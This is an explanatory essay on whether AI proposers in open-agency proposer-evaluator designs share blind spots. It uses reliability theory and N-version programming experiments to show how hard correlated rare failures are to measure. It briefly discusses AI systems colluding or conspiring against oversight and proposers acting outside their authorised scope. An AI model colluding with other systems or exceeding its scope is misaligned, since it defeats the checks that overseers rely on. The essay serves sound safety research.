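# Estimating whether AI proposers fail together on rare and unobserved failures

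## What has to be known about a set of AI proposers

A proposer-evaluator design organises AI systems so that no single model both decides what to do and does it. Several models, the proposers, each draw up a candidate plan or answer without seeing the others' output. An evaluator, which may be another model, an ordinary program or a person, judges the candidates and chooses among them, and a separate step carries out the choice. The design improves safety only to the extent that the models do not share blind spots, because it relies on another model's proposal or the evaluator's scrutiny to reveal one model's mistake.

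Eric Drexler proposed the design in *The Open Agency Model* for large and consequential tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts it with the "unitary agent" of older AI safety debates, a single system that plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. In an open agency, generative models produce diverse plans on request, and diverse critics help to select among them. Most proposals are discarded. Task-bound agents carry out the selected plan in increments, under independent monitoring. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* names four roles (proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing) and has humans do the choosing, with advice from competing AIs. The researcher who writes as davidad built on the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In a note added in 2024, he wrote that he still counts Safeguarded AI, his programme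 at the British research agency ARIA, as an open agency architecture.

Drexler says that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and that large general-purpose models could fill any or all of the roles. Three proposers may therefore be copies of one model, or models from rival companies that learned from much the same text, and the organisation chart would be the same in both cases.

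His argument for diversity also answers a different worry, collusion. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make it hard for AI systems to conspire: many actors, different histories and objectives, restricted communication, and one-off decisions. Conspiracy requires cooperation towards an improper goal, but two models that never communicate can leave out the same precaution because neither learned that it mattered. Restricting communication therefore does not prevent shared blind spots. Another of his essays, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, holds that trustworthiness comes from task and governance structures and does not require every component to be reliable. That may well be right about collusion, but for blind spots it depends on the empirical premise that the unreliable components do not fail on the same tasks.

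### Which joint failure does the harm

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard engineering definition of failure, in which a system fails when it departs from its explicitly specified or implicitly expected behaviour. By this definition, a proposer fails when its plan breaks a stated requirement or one that everybody took for granted.

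Suppose three proposers each plan a change to a hospital's patient database. If none of the plans includes a backup, the evaluator has no sound plan to choose. If only one plan leaves out the backup, the evaluator has sound plans to choose from, but it may prefer the shorter plan without a backup if it gives backups no weight. Both situations can lead to harm, but they call for different measurements.

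If every proposed plan is flawed, an evaluator that must choose one of them will choose a flawed plan, however skilled it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that no vote, router or other rule that outputs one of the members' answers can be right more often than one minus the rate at which all members are wrong. An evaluator that can reject every proposal or write its own plan can avoid this limit, but only if it notices that something is wrong. It may have little evidence of that because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out, a mistake shared by all the agents looks to an operator like successful corroboration.

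When only one plan has a flaw, the outcome depends on whether the evaluator can detect it, and adding proposers can increase the risk. Ten proposers that each fail independently once in 1,000 tasks will almost never all fail together, but they will give the evaluator at least one flawed plan about once in 100 tasks. If the evaluator has the same blind spot as the proposer that failed, it may choose the flawed plan, and the proposers' independence does not prevent this.

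The analysis of overlap should therefore include the evaluator too, even if it comes from another developer. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the judge, although the experimenters had expected it to. A judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger judge from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than the two Qwen models of different size had with each other. The experiment covered six arrangements and two different judges, which is enough to show that using a different family does not always reduce shared errors, but too little to establish a general rule.

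### The rates and how they relate

Every rate below is defined for a stated distribution of tasks, meaning which tasks the system will meet and how often. If that distribution changes, all the rates change.

The *failure rate* of a proposer is the probability that it fails on a task drawn at random from that distribution. The *joint failure rate* of two particular proposers is the probability that both fail on the same task. The *all-fail rate* is the probability that every proposer in the set fails on the same task. This is the quantity in Chen's ceiling. For a set of two proposers, the joint failure rate and the all-fail rate are the same.

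Two proposers fail jointly in this sense when both their plans go wrong on the same task, even if the mistakes differ. If they do differ, the evaluator may at least see a disagreement. The main analysis in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures only how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and it found substantial overlap. This rate helps predict whether the evaluator will get a warning when both proposers are wrong, but it does not measure how often both are wrong.

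Two further numbers compare a joint failure rate with what chance would produce. The *dependence ratio* is the joint failure rate divided by the product of the two failure rates. It equals 1 when the failures are independent and rises with overlap. The *phi correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two pass/fail records. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and p₁₂ is the joint failure rate, then

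φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

Phi is 0 under independence and reaches 1 when two proposers fail on exactly the same tasks.

Take two proposers, A and B, that each fail once in 1,000 tasks. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million tasks. If their failures coincide completely, they fail together once in 1,000 tasks, and B adds nothing to A. The test record of either proposer alone is the same in both situations. Between the extremes lie cases such as these:

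| Probability that B fails, given that A fails | Joint failure rate | Dependence ratio | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independence) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.099 |
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Readers need the proposers' failure rates to interpret either phi or the dependence ratio. Phi can be misleading when failures are rare. For the two proposers in the table, a phi of 0.1 means a joint failure rate a hundred times higher than independence implies, though most readers would take that value as near-independence. The dependence ratio is hard to interpret alone because its maximum depends on the failure rates. If two proposers each fail on a tenth of tasks, a ratio of 10 means they always fail together, while for the pair in the table it means they share one failure in a hundred.

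Both measures are in use. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares how often three observers are all wrong with how often they would be if their errors were independent, and reports ratios of 4.7 to 18.6 for copies of Anthropic's Claude models. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) builds its theory on a single correlation between agents' correctness records, but notes that one coefficient may not capture the dependence in real systems.

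Chen proves that with three or more proposers, pairwise correlations do not determine the all-fail rate. Suppose three proposers each fail on 100 of 10,000 tasks, and each pair fails together on ten. The dependence ratio is then 10 for every pair, and phi is about 0.09. If the ten tasks are the same for every pair, all three proposers fail together on ten tasks. If each pair has its own ten, all three never fail together. The pairwise figures are identical in both cases, but only in the second does every task get at least one sound proposal.

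### Common, rare and unobserved failures

How much a tester can learn about these rates depends on the kind of failure. *Common failures*, such as wrong answers to difficult mathematics questions, occur often enough in ordinary testing that a tester can count the tasks on which two proposers fail together and divide by the total number of tasks.

A *rare failure* is of a known type but happens too seldom for ordinary testing to measure its probability. In a well-trained model, acting outside the authorised scope may be an example. Because the type is known, a tester can write tasks that invite it and an evaluator can check for it. Joint failures are harder to count, since the independent pair in the table would fail together on average only once in a million representative tasks.

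An *unobserved failure type* is one that no test or incident has yet shown. Nobody has written a test for it, and the evaluator's instructions do not mention it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a pedestrian who ended up under the wheels of a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise. They ask whether any test set would have included pedestrians being thrown there. They add that training would probably have covered other objects, such as traffic cones, so the problem shared by several perception systems would be generalisation.

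The example also shows that whether a failure counts as rare or unobserved depends on how it is described. "A person under the wheels" was perhaps a new type of failure, but it is also a case of "an object under the wheels", which is a known type. Tests for exceeding authorised scope may likewise miss a way of exceeding it that nobody had imagined. Once an incident has occurred, its type is known and testers can look for more cases of it.

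### Why visible variety is weak evidence

Generative models easily produce proposals that differ in wording, format or line of reasoning, and this variety gives an impression of independent minds. Drexler himself describes diverse outputs as the normal response to different prompts and random-number seeds, and a new seed does not supply knowledge that the model lacks.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen models answered Fermi questions, which ask for a rough numerical estimate. The models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Their average errors, compared question by question, correlated at 0.827, or at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme items, and errors in the answer key explained little of this. But two teammates' answers scattered independently around the mean for their question, with correlations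 between −0.010 and +0.032, so anyone watching a team would have seen healthy variation despite the shared error.

Differences in which tasks two proposers get right are better evidence of independence than differences in wording, because they show that the two do not fail on identical tasks. But they are still evidence about frequent failures, not rare ones. Suppose two proposers each fail independently on a tenth of ordinary tasks, but both always fail on a special class that makes up one task in 1,000. Over the whole distribution, the dependence ratio is 1.08 and phi is 0.009. A test of 1,000 tasks would contain roughly ten joint failures that occur by chance and about one from the special class. The two proposers would look independent by all the usual measures, even though the second adds nothing on the special class.

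Overlap can also vary across the situations a system meets. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates error correlations separately for a "good" and a "bad" state of the item under vote. Some pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors in the bad state, especially on questions of fact and truthfulness. Where many small models voted in nearly constant patterns, the correlations were too unstable to use.

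### The central difficulty

A designer estimates how much proposers' failures overlap from failures that have already happened, then applies the estimate to other failures. For common failures, this is ordinary sampling. For rare ones, the designer must assume that whatever makes two proposers fail together or separately on frequent mistakes also does so on infrequent ones. For unobserved types, the designer must extend that assumption to causes that nobody has identified. If two proposers each commit a given failure once in 1,000 tasks, their joint failure rate can be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000, and their record on other kinds of failure does not narrow that range without some argument about causes.

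The probability that all the proposers fail together can depend heavily on whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Their safeguards are alignment techniques, not proposers, but the same calculation applies. They consider it inherently uncertain whether different techniques would fail together in new circumstances, though they think analysis can give some insight.

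Bloomfield and Rushby go further and argue that there is "no feasible way to validate failure independence" and no strong reason to believe in it. Some circumstances are hard for every component to interpret, and such cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers consider more of them. Bloomfield and Rushby do accept that engineers can gain modest confidence in independence and can detect signs of its absence. Observing two proposers fail together on common tasks is therefore a clear warning, while observing them fail separately is only limited reassurance.

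The remaining evidence is indirect. Probability theory determines how tightly a given count of failures can bound the true failure rates. In controlled experiments, researchers run separately written programs on identical inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, revives a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson using programs written by AI agents, and records whether each program passes or fails on each of a million inputs. Benchmarks supply large numbers of common errors from models already in use, and rare-event methods try to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting failures. Red teams search for inputs that make one model fail, then try them on others. Facts about training data, base models and training methods can point to a common cause before any failure appears, and incident reports sometimes contain the first description of a failure that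 no tester had thought of.

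## What failure counts can and cannot establish

Suppose a tester gives the same 10,000 tasks to two proposers, A and B, and finds no task on which both fail. If the tasks are a random sample of those the system will meet, and the tester marks every answer correctly, this result puts an upper limit on the joint failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, or about 3 in 10,000 for this test.

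That bound is loose. If A and B each fail once in 1,000 tasks, seeing no joint failures in 10,000 tests is compatible with a joint failure rate 300 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

The bound is loose because only the few tasks that a proposer fails provide information about overlap. Each proposer failed about ten of the 10,000 tasks. B succeeded on all ten of the tasks that A failed, but at 95% confidence this is compatible with B failing as many as 26% of the tasks that A fails. The thousands of tasks on which both proposers succeeded show that failures are uncommon, but not whether those failures coincide.

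Ruling out dependence between rare failures takes many tests. If A and B each fail on one task in 1,000, a tester needs about 300 failures of A, with no joint failure among them, to show that B fails on at most one in 100 of A's failures. That takes about 300,000 tests, and the limit is still ten times B's overall failure rate, which allows a dependence ratio of 10. Lowering the limit on the ratio to 2 for a pair that really is independent takes about 6 million tests, because the tester would then expect six joint failures by chance, and a count of six has a 95% upper limit of about twelve. Running B only on the tasks that A has already failed nearly halves the total number of runs, but the tester still has to find A's failures.

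Evidence against independence requires much less data. An independent pair with these failure rates would have only about a 1% chance of producing any joint failure in 10,000 tests, so a single joint failure is fairly strong evidence of overlap.

An upper bound on a failure rate should also be reported with its confidence level, because the same data support different bounds at different levels. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, notes that 4,602 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, below 0.5 in 1,000 with 90% confidence, or below 0.15 in 1,000 with 50% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to larger sets of proposers. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong, but the upper limit on the rate at which all 52 fail together was still about 3%.

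### Why testing does not reach very low rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers took over flight controls. The usual requirement for critical equipment was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such reliability by testing. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. A laboratory running 10,000 copies of the system at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

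Engineers could use redundancy to get round this, by measuring the failure rates of moderately reliable programs and multiplying them, but only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, written by separate teams from one specification, that control a machine by majority vote. The system fails when at least two of them err on the same input. If each errs once in a million inputs, independently, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the same measured failure rates are compatible with any probability of system failure from zero to about 1% per hour.

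The reason lies in the formula for the system's failure rate:

P(system fails) = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃,

where P₁₂ is the joint failure rate of programs 1 and 2, and P₁₂₃ is the all-fail rate. The pair terms stand alone, with no small number multiplying them. No pair's joint failure rate can exceed the system's failure rate, so a system that fails once in a billion inputs must have joint failure rates at least that low. Anyone who tries to measure them directly is back to waiting for events too rare to observe.

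Butler and Finelli also show how a long clean record can mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the programs were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

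When joint failures are too rare to count, a general law might still give their rate as a function of quantities that are easy to measure. Independence is the simplest law of this kind. But researchers can check such a law only on programs that fail together often enough to observe, and must then extrapolate it to programs that hardly ever fail. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute such a law, as Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted independence, but can never confirm one for very low failure rates.

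Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same view in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that an observer who starts from ignorance and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer therefore needs to see about a billion hours of safe operation to be confident of a billion more, unless they had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

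The same reasoning applies to AI proposers. If a system handles a million tasks a year and all its proposers should fail together at most once a decade, they must all fail on no more than one in 10 million tasks. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes 30 million representative tests without such a failure, which is as many tasks as the system handles in thirty years.

Success in earlier projects is also limited evidence that a method will work in the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and an observer who began with no knowledge of the method should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten sets of proposers with low overlap, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of not having low overlap. This calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood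 and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects. The assumption is probably no easier to defend for AI models, whose training data, size and training methods often change together.

Repairing faults as they appear does not remove the limit either. Frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input to below 0.1% as its programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued, the last bug that had to be removed to meet the aviation requirement would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Developers who retrain models on the shared failures that testers find also remove the most frequent ones first.

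Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument twenty years on, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), and found its basic message still valid. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence required. They corrected the common misreading that they had set it at a fixed number, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computing and fast simulation now make very long tests feasible. As tests get longer, doubts about the test itself matter more, especially doubts about the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each output is correct.

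In an example from Littlewood's 2007 lecture, a modelled assessor's confidence that a system met its target fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after more than 17,000 tests without failure. The perfect record could mean that the system was very good or that the oracle was defective, and given the assessor's starting beliefs, the tests made the second explanation more likely.

This doubt is serious for AI proposers when another model marks the answers. If the marker shares a blind spot with both proposers, it will record their joint failure as a joint success. Let s be the share of joint failures that the marker detects. If no joint failures are recorded, the bound is 3/(sn), not 3/n. A marker that misses half of all joint failures doubles the bound, and there is no bound for a type of failure that the marker never detects.

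### Tasks that are difficult for everyone

Failure counts alone don't explain why two proposers should fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. Some inputs cause no failures, while others cause a sizeable fraction of the programs to fail. The difficulty function θ(x) is the fraction of the population that fails on task x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors.

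Now draw two programs at random from the population, separately, and give both the same randomly chosen task. Once the task is fixed, the failure of one program carries no information about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all tasks gives the joint failure rate:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and its square would be the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The actual joint failure rate exceeds that square by the variance of difficulty. The equation rearranges the definition of variance.

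Two programs drawn from one population fail together, on average, at least as often as they would by chance, because the variance in difficulty across tasks cannot be negative. They match the chance rate only if every task is equally difficult. Otherwise, when one program fails, the task is probably one of the difficult ones, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The effect can be large even when no task is very difficult. Suppose the difficulty is 0.1 on 1% of tasks, so that nine programs in ten succeed on them, and zero on all others. The failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, and if programs failed independently, the joint failure rate would be one in a million. The true joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, 100 times higher. If all failures fall within a share s of the tasks, and those tasks are equally difficult, the dependence ratio is 1/s whatever that difficulty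 is, so it depends only on how tightly the failures cluster.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of real difficulty functions, so they postulated some. In one, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the population to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. With this difficulty function, a majority vote needs seventeen programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

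An input can be difficult for several programs even if their programmers made unrelated mistakes. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs whose output is "yes" if any of several conditions holds. A mistake in computing one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. When no other condition is true, mistakes in two such programs can show on the same input.

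The population in this model is an idealisation. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the model describes the average pair drawn at random, whereas an engineer needs to know about a specific pair. Eckhardt and Lee themselves note that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, just as a fair coin may land heads twice.

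Eckhardt and Lee's model can be applied more directly to AI proposers, because a language model's answer to the same task often varies from one run to the next. Each language model therefore has its own difficulty function, which gives the probability that a single run fails on a given task. If the proposers do not communicate and their random draws are separate, their runs are independent once the task is fixed. Eckhardt and Lee's equation then holds exactly for two copies of one language model, and the copies fail together at least as often as they would by chance. If the language model always gives the same answer to a task, its difficulty is 0 or 1 on every task, and the copies fail on exactly the same tasks.

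### When the difficulty functions differ

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). What is difficult for one method may be easy for another, so each has its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same tasks tend to be difficult for A and B, and negative if the tasks that are difficult for A tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, they fail together less often than chance would predict. For instance, A and B never fail together if A fails only on one 1% of tasks, a tenth of the time, and B fails at the same rate only on a different 1%.

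*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely, but adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even without one. It is the worst case in the sense that the joint failure rate of A and B cannot exceed the average of the joint failure rates for two copies of A and for two copies of B, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative.

An average can hide individual swaps that raise the joint failure rate, though. Suppose A is a strong model and B is a weaker one from another developer. On the difficult 1% of tasks, A fails a tenth of the time and B always fails. Two copies of A fail together on one task in 10,000, while A and B fail together on one in 1,000, so replacing the second copy of A with B makes the joint failure rate ten times as high.

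Covariance can raise the joint failure rate by far more than it can lower it. If two proposers each fail once in 1,000 tasks and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million tasks. Covariance can at best reduce that rate to zero, and at worst multiply it by 1,000, to one in 1,000.

Real faults can be positively or negatively dependent. Bishop reports an experiment on programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers switched individual faults on and measured the dependence ratio for every pair. Some ratios were far above 1 and others far below. The strongly negative cases arose because one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. Two AI proposers might complement each other similarly if one erred only by refusing safe actions and the other only by permitting unsafe ones. That would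 be a reason to expect low overlap on a particular decision, but not on decisions where both tend to err in the same direction.

To use either equation, an assessor has to know how difficulty varies, but *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* observes that for software the assessor usually knows only the overall failure probability. It studies a safety system in which one part contains software and the other only hardware. Engineers know or can estimate how the hardware's difficulty varies, so they can still put a useful bound on the joint failure rate. The simplest such bound is that if the hardware fails with probability at most h on every kind of demand, the joint failure rate cannot exceed h times the software's failure rate.

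The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain paired a software-based primary protection system with a hardwired secondary one. According to Littlewood, the whole protection system could fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. The first plan allowed one failure in 10,000 demands for the primary system and one in 1,000 for the secondary. The regulators would accept only one in 1,000 for the software, but the station got its licence after the secondary system was judged ten times better than first thought. Both pairs of rates multiply to one in 10 million, but the product equals the joint failure rate only if the covariance between the two systems' failures is zero.

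A conventional planning program with well-understood weak points could fill the hardware's role when paired with an AI proposer. Two large language models could not provide the same kind of bound, because nobody knows the maximum of either model's difficulty function or which tasks produce it.

### Why pairs do not settle larger sets

If N proposers are drawn from one population, the probability that they all fail is E[θᴺ]. Failure rates for single proposers and pairs determine E[θ] and E[θ²], but they do not determine E[θᴺ] for larger N.

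Suppose each of three proposers fails on 10% of tasks, and each pair fails together on 2%. The dependence ratio is 2 for every pair, and phi is 0.11. Both columns below fit these figures:

| Outcome per 1,000 tasks | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No proposer fails | 760 | 740 |
| Exactly one fails | 180 | 240 |
| Exactly two fail | 60 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0 | 20 |

In Case 2 the third proposer does nothing to reduce the all-fail rate of the other two.

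Chen's proof shows why pairwise failure rates don't determine how often all proposers fail together. For three interchangeable proposers, let q₀, q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that none, one, two or three of them fail. Each proposer's failure rate is (q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃)/3, each pair's joint failure rate is (q₂ + 3q₃)/3, and the four probabilities add up to 1. These are three equations for four unknowns, so raising q₃ and q₁ while lowering q₂ and q₀ in the right proportions changes the all-fail rate without changing the individual or pairwise rates.

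Even exact independence between every two proposers does not determine how often all of them fail together. In Chen's example, three proposers each fail half the time and every pair is independent, so phi is zero for every pair. The all-fail rate can be 0 or 25%, whereas full independence would give 12.5%. The relative gap can be much larger when failures are rarer. If three proposers each fail once in 1,000 tasks and every pair is independent, all three could still fail together on one task in a million, whereas full independence would give one in a billion.

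The proposers cannot all fail together more often than any two of them do, so the lowest joint failure rate of any pair is an upper bound for the whole set. If a designer knows only the pairwise rates, adding a fourth or fifth proposer does not justify a tighter bound unless one of the new pairs fails together even less often.

### A common shock

The gap between pairs and larger sets matters most when there is a common shock, a small class of tasks on which every proposer fails. In terms of the difficulty function, a common shock is a class on which difficulty equals 1. Let such tasks occur with probability π, and let the proposers fail independently with probability a on all other tasks. Chen gives the all-fail rate for N proposers as

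π + (1 − π)aᴺ.

As N grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays. No number of additional proposers can bring the all-fail rate below π.

Suppose the shock has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the proposers otherwise fail independently on 1% of tasks. Phi for any pair is then about 0.001, and the dependence ratio is 1.1. The rounded all-fail rates are these:

| Number of proposers | With the common shock | Under independence | Ratio |
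|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 11 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 |

The pairwise estimate is nearly right for two proposers and wrong by a factor of 100,000 for five.

Checking whether all five proposers failed on the same task is far more informative than counting the joint failures of pairs. A tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one common shock. But a single task on which all five failed would be enough to reject independence, because independent proposers would all fail together on only one task in 10 billion. Testers should therefore record which proposers failed on each task, not just the pairwise correlations.

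The factor of 100,000 comes from numbers chosen for the example. On a mathematics benchmark, Chen found that 67 models all failed together about 2.5 times as often as a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted. This error is much smaller, but it concerns failures common enough to count.

### Failures outside the tested distribution

A random sample of real tasks gives some protection even against types of failure that nobody has imagined. The 3/n bound covers such a failure as long as the tasks that trigger it had their proper chance of entering the sample and the marker can recognise the failure when it happens.

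Tests often miss the first of these conditions. Suppose that a share w of the tasks in real use belongs to a class that the test distribution leaves out, such as tasks involving a tool that did not exist when the tests were written. A clean record of n tests limits the joint failure rate on the remaining tasks to 3/n. On the missing class the proposers might fail together every time. The most that the tester can then claim is

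joint failure rate in use ≤ 3/n + w.

With a million clean tests, the first term is 3 in a million. If one real task in 10,000 belongs to the missing class, the second term is more than thirty times as large. Further tests from the same distribution do not reduce the second term.

Even a seemingly minor change in the questions can make a limit on shared failures inapplicable. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions and asked for free responses, all eighteen models tested failed on ten of them, or 13%. None of the same questions had caused all the models to fail in multiple-choice form. The upper limit of 3% was a sound inference about multiple-choice questions, but it did not apply to questions in another form.

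In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. An estimate of w would at least show how much the bound leaves out, but the tests cannot provide one because none of them came from the missing class.

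## Experiments with independently written programs

Programs that have all passed an acceptance test may still contain faults, and passing does not show whether those faults will make them fail together. If a machine can check the outputs quickly, researchers can find out by running the programs on far more inputs. Knight and Leveson did this in the mid-1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, to test N-version programming, in which separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification and a voter takes the majority output.

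### Failures that the acceptance tests missed

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes as points in a plane, evaluates fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and agreed not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each was given a different set of tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

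Passing 200 tests is weak evidence of reliability, because a program that fails on one in 1,000 inputs has an 82% chance of passing them all. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs but still had about a one in seven chance of passing a 200-input acceptance test.

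To test independence, Knight and Leveson counted the inputs on which at least two programs failed. If the failure rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that no program fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). With P₁ as the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. For n inputs and K observed coincidences, the test statistic is

z = (K − nP) / √[nP(1 − P)].

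If the programs had failed independently, about 127 coincident failures would be expected, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, but the programs produced 1,255. The z statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

The excess was much greater for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the expected number would be less than one. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

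The overlap also varied widely between pairs of programs, so an average over all pairs can be a poor guide to a particular pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them, which gives a dependence ratio of about 1,070. But the least reliable program, also from Irvine, shared only 15 failures with a different Virginia program, when about 11 would be expected by chance.

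Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Similar mistakes did not always lead to joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reports apparently different mistakes that caused correlated failures, because certain special inputs were hard to handle correctly in several parts of the solution.

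Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations for why so many shared faults survived the acceptance tests. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, which is what the difficulty function describes, or compilers and tests may tend to catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and miss the misconceptions that many people hold. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. If the second is, testing AI proposers individually and repairing the faults found could leave them with failures that overlap more than before.

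### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped originate N-version programming, and several of his former students did not accept the experiment as a test of the technique. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main objection was that students had written the programs as a class project, and that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' earlier experiments, and that nobody had run a controlled comparison of development processes. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that likewise rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. That study used methods close to the critics' own, and one of the critics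 was among its researchers.

The critics also cited their own study of six flight-control programs, in which developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had never tested whether the programs failed independently, and that counting identical faults was the wrong measure because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Given the cosine mistake and the findings of Brilliant and colleagues, they were right that such a count can't replace a record of which programs fail on which inputs.

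Knight and Leveson also disagreed with a critic about what counts as failure. The critic argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, so programs that fail in different ways should not count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails when it cannot produce the required output. For AI proposers, whether different failures should count depends on whether refusing to act is safe. An evaluator that sees three different bad plans may stop, which is enough if the task can wait but not if a hospital needs its database back within the hour.

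The critics' later work partly supports their case. Bishop reports that in the six-program study only two common faults out of 93 came from the specification, and that both arose from procedural mistakes. The next experiment used a corrected procedure and found no specification faults after acceptance testing. On average, its groups of three programs voting together failed about 13 times less often than a single program, whereas the improvement in the NASA study was only fourfold. A stricter process evidently can reduce shared faults, but these results don't justify assuming that programs fail independently.

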